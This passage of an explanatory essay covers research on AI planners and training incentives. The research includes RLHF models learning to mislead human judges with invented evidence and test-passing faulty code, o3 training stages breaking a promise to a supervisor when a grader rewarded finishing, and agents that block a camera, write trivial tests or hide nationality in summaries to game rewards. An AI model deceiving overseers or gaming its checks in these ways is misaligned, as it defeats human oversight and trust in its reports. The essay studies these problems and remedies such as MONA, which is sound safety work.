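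Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online whether the lie about the door was acceptable. One group imagined telling it to a human teammate, another judged a robot that told it to a human, and a third imagined telling it to a robot. About 60 per cent of the third group approved. Across all the misleading behaviours, people judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a person who did so, and opinion was split between clear approval and clear disapproval. When the teammate was going to find out about the lie, only the group with a robot teammate still approved.

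People were much more comfortable with a true summary, that the two sides of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map, even if the rescuer hadn't used this fact in planning. Only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate objected. Such a summary can be as short as the lie without giving the commander a false belief.

The study was a thought experiment, and participants read in the questions that the lie made the explanation more effective. No group answered as the person being deceived, so the answers don't show what supervisors would accept from their own robots.

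### What a reward for approval encourages

Designers can build a rule about true corrections into a classical planner, but a language model learns much of its behaviour from rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Training adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings, which strengthens whatever behaviour people tend to approve.

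Let *g* be the share of a planner's plans that are good. If H and F are again the shares of good and bad plans that the supervisor approves, the overall approval rate is

*g*H + (1 − *g*)F.

Training can raise the approval rate by producing more good plans, which raises *g*, or by making bad plans more convincing, which raises F. Suppose half the plans are good, and the supervisor approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones. The approval rate is 65 per cent. Raising either *g* or F by 10 percentage points increases it to 70 per cent, so training would favour whichever change is easier to learn.

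A planner's reward for making better plans depends on the difference between H and F. The people in the experiment with six everyday tasks trusted correct and flawed plans equally. If they had also approved them equally often, a planner trained on their approval would have gained nothing by making more of its plans correct.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small language models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward depended on whether each program passed its two simplest tests, to imitate the checks that people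 tended to make.

Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Correctness hardly changed, but people approved more outputs and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | All judgements that were mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
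| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

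Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task were not given the passages. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on whether they sounded convincing.

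Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward training with the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, the training with the task-specific reward, or the full programming experiment, where the software had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

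In a reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen's team defended omitting the passages as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long article either. Even if they are right, the original paper didn't mention this choice, and its figures shouldn't be taken as typical of well-run training. Both sets of results fit the formula for approval. Correct answers earned little extra reward when the reward model lacked the passage, because it could barely distinguish them from wrong ones, and earned more when it had the passage.

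### Siding with the grader

Many newer models learn from automated graders, such as programs that test code. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that serves the developers behaves the same as one that pursues a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For example, one copy's documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and users who preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

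The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to favour the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, although the model trained to favour users often still leaned towards the grader.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

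A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The models broke the promise this often:

| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
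| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model from late in training kept its promise more reliably than the early one when the grader rewarded honesty, but broke it far more often when the grader rewarded finishing. A developer who tested it only under a grader known to reward honesty would have thought that training had made it more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

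To a supervisor, a promise like this resembles a limit written into the plan, and whether the late model kept it depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The evidence comes from stages of one training run before OpenAI had given the model safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 would behave. The invented documents may also have affected the model in ways the researchers didn't intend.

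### Rewarding each step by its forecast

One proposed remedy changes when the reward arrives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step *i* gets credit for its own reward and for those that follow:

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early action that makes a later evaluation easier to fool therefore gets credit when the trick succeeds. For example, a robot that gives the commander a false correction would get credit for it when the commander approves the resulting plan.

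Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it gives each action credit only for

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward and *A*ᵢ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer at the time.

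Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated grid where a program has to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the task as soon as it detects a box going in. Each box earns a point, so the program can earn two points by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task as intended.

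Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact rates for this experiment from the data that Farquhar's team had released. Heath also replaced the perfect forecasts with ones learned from examples, and the last row gives the best result:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
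| MONA, learned forecasts | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe. Heath trained that program for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and a program that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. With longer training, it might have become better at the task or learned to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues also had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program itself. This is like letting an agent set the acceptance criteria for its own plan. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then write a program that passed it without solving the problem. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

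The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the forecasts. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted which decision earned the reward. Ordinary training led the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and MONA prevented this. But the problem returned when the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. A summary that secretly conveyed nationality led to a better-rewarded decision, so it received more approval.

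MONA also doesn't help when a single step can mislead the overseer. A false explanation that sounds useful earns approval immediately, with no later reward needed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest keeping steps small enough for people to evaluate and using other methods to catch deception within a step.

### Good plans the overseer can't foresee

The overseer's foresight also limits what the system can learn. The best-known example is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by how promising it looked would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

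The same problem arises with the original rescue map. An overseer with the commander's old map would predict that a move towards p6 leads to a solid wall, so the robot would learn to clear the rubble instead. An explicable planner would also clear the rubble, but it has the better route in its model and chooses not to use it, while a system trained with MONA may never learn that route.

The system can use plans that the overseer couldn't devise, because people can often recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts of how well an expert would do after each step are correct, the trained system earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. If the forecasts are instead based on the best possible policy, the system earns as much measured reward as that policy.

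Letting the robot explain a step before the overseer scores it could recover some of the good plans. If the robot showed that the walls had fallen, the overseer would approve the move towards p6. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations make it easier to mislead the overseer in a single step, because the score then depends partly on how persuasive the explanation is. The overseer would need a way to check the explanation, such as a photograph of the gap.

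Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate. For present systems, they recommend better monitoring instead, because the harm these systems can do is still limited.

### When expectations reveal the real goal

A planner may need to consider what its supervisor expects, because it knows the task only through the goal that someone gave it, and that goal may be incomplete. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue in *Goal Alignment* that people often state the wrong goal because they misjudge how the system will behave.

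Suppose the commander asks only for a photograph. On their map, the robot takes the p1–p8 route and never touches the corridor between p2 and p3, so they don't think to add that the corridor must stay open for the medical team. If the robot could reach the target more easily by pushing debris into that corridor, the stated goal would allow it. A robot that stayed close to the plan the commander expected would leave the corridor alone, even though nobody had told it about the medical team.

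The plan a person expects from a robot can provide evidence about their real goal, even when it rests on false beliefs about the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose an interactive method that uses this evidence to work out what the person wanted. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) applies the idea to reward functions. It counts a reward function as wrongly specified when the resulting behaviour doesn't meet the user's expectations. A user may misunderstand the system so badly that no reward function both produces the desired result and looks right to them. Asking them to check the reward function wouldn't help then, but asking what they expect to happen might.

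Using expectations as evidence is different from rewarding approval. If the commander states what they expect before the robot explains anything, the robot can't have influenced the answer. Approval comes after the explanation, so a planner trained to get approval can benefit from making its explanations more persuasive.

When an unexpected plan looks wrong to the commander, the planner has to work out whether the commander lacks a fact or the goal lacks a requirement. It can start by giving the relevant facts and the evidence for them. If the commander accepts that the direct path is blocked and still objects to debris in the corridor, the planner should ask what the goal left out. A planner rewarded only for approval would have an incentive to try a more persuasive explanation instead.
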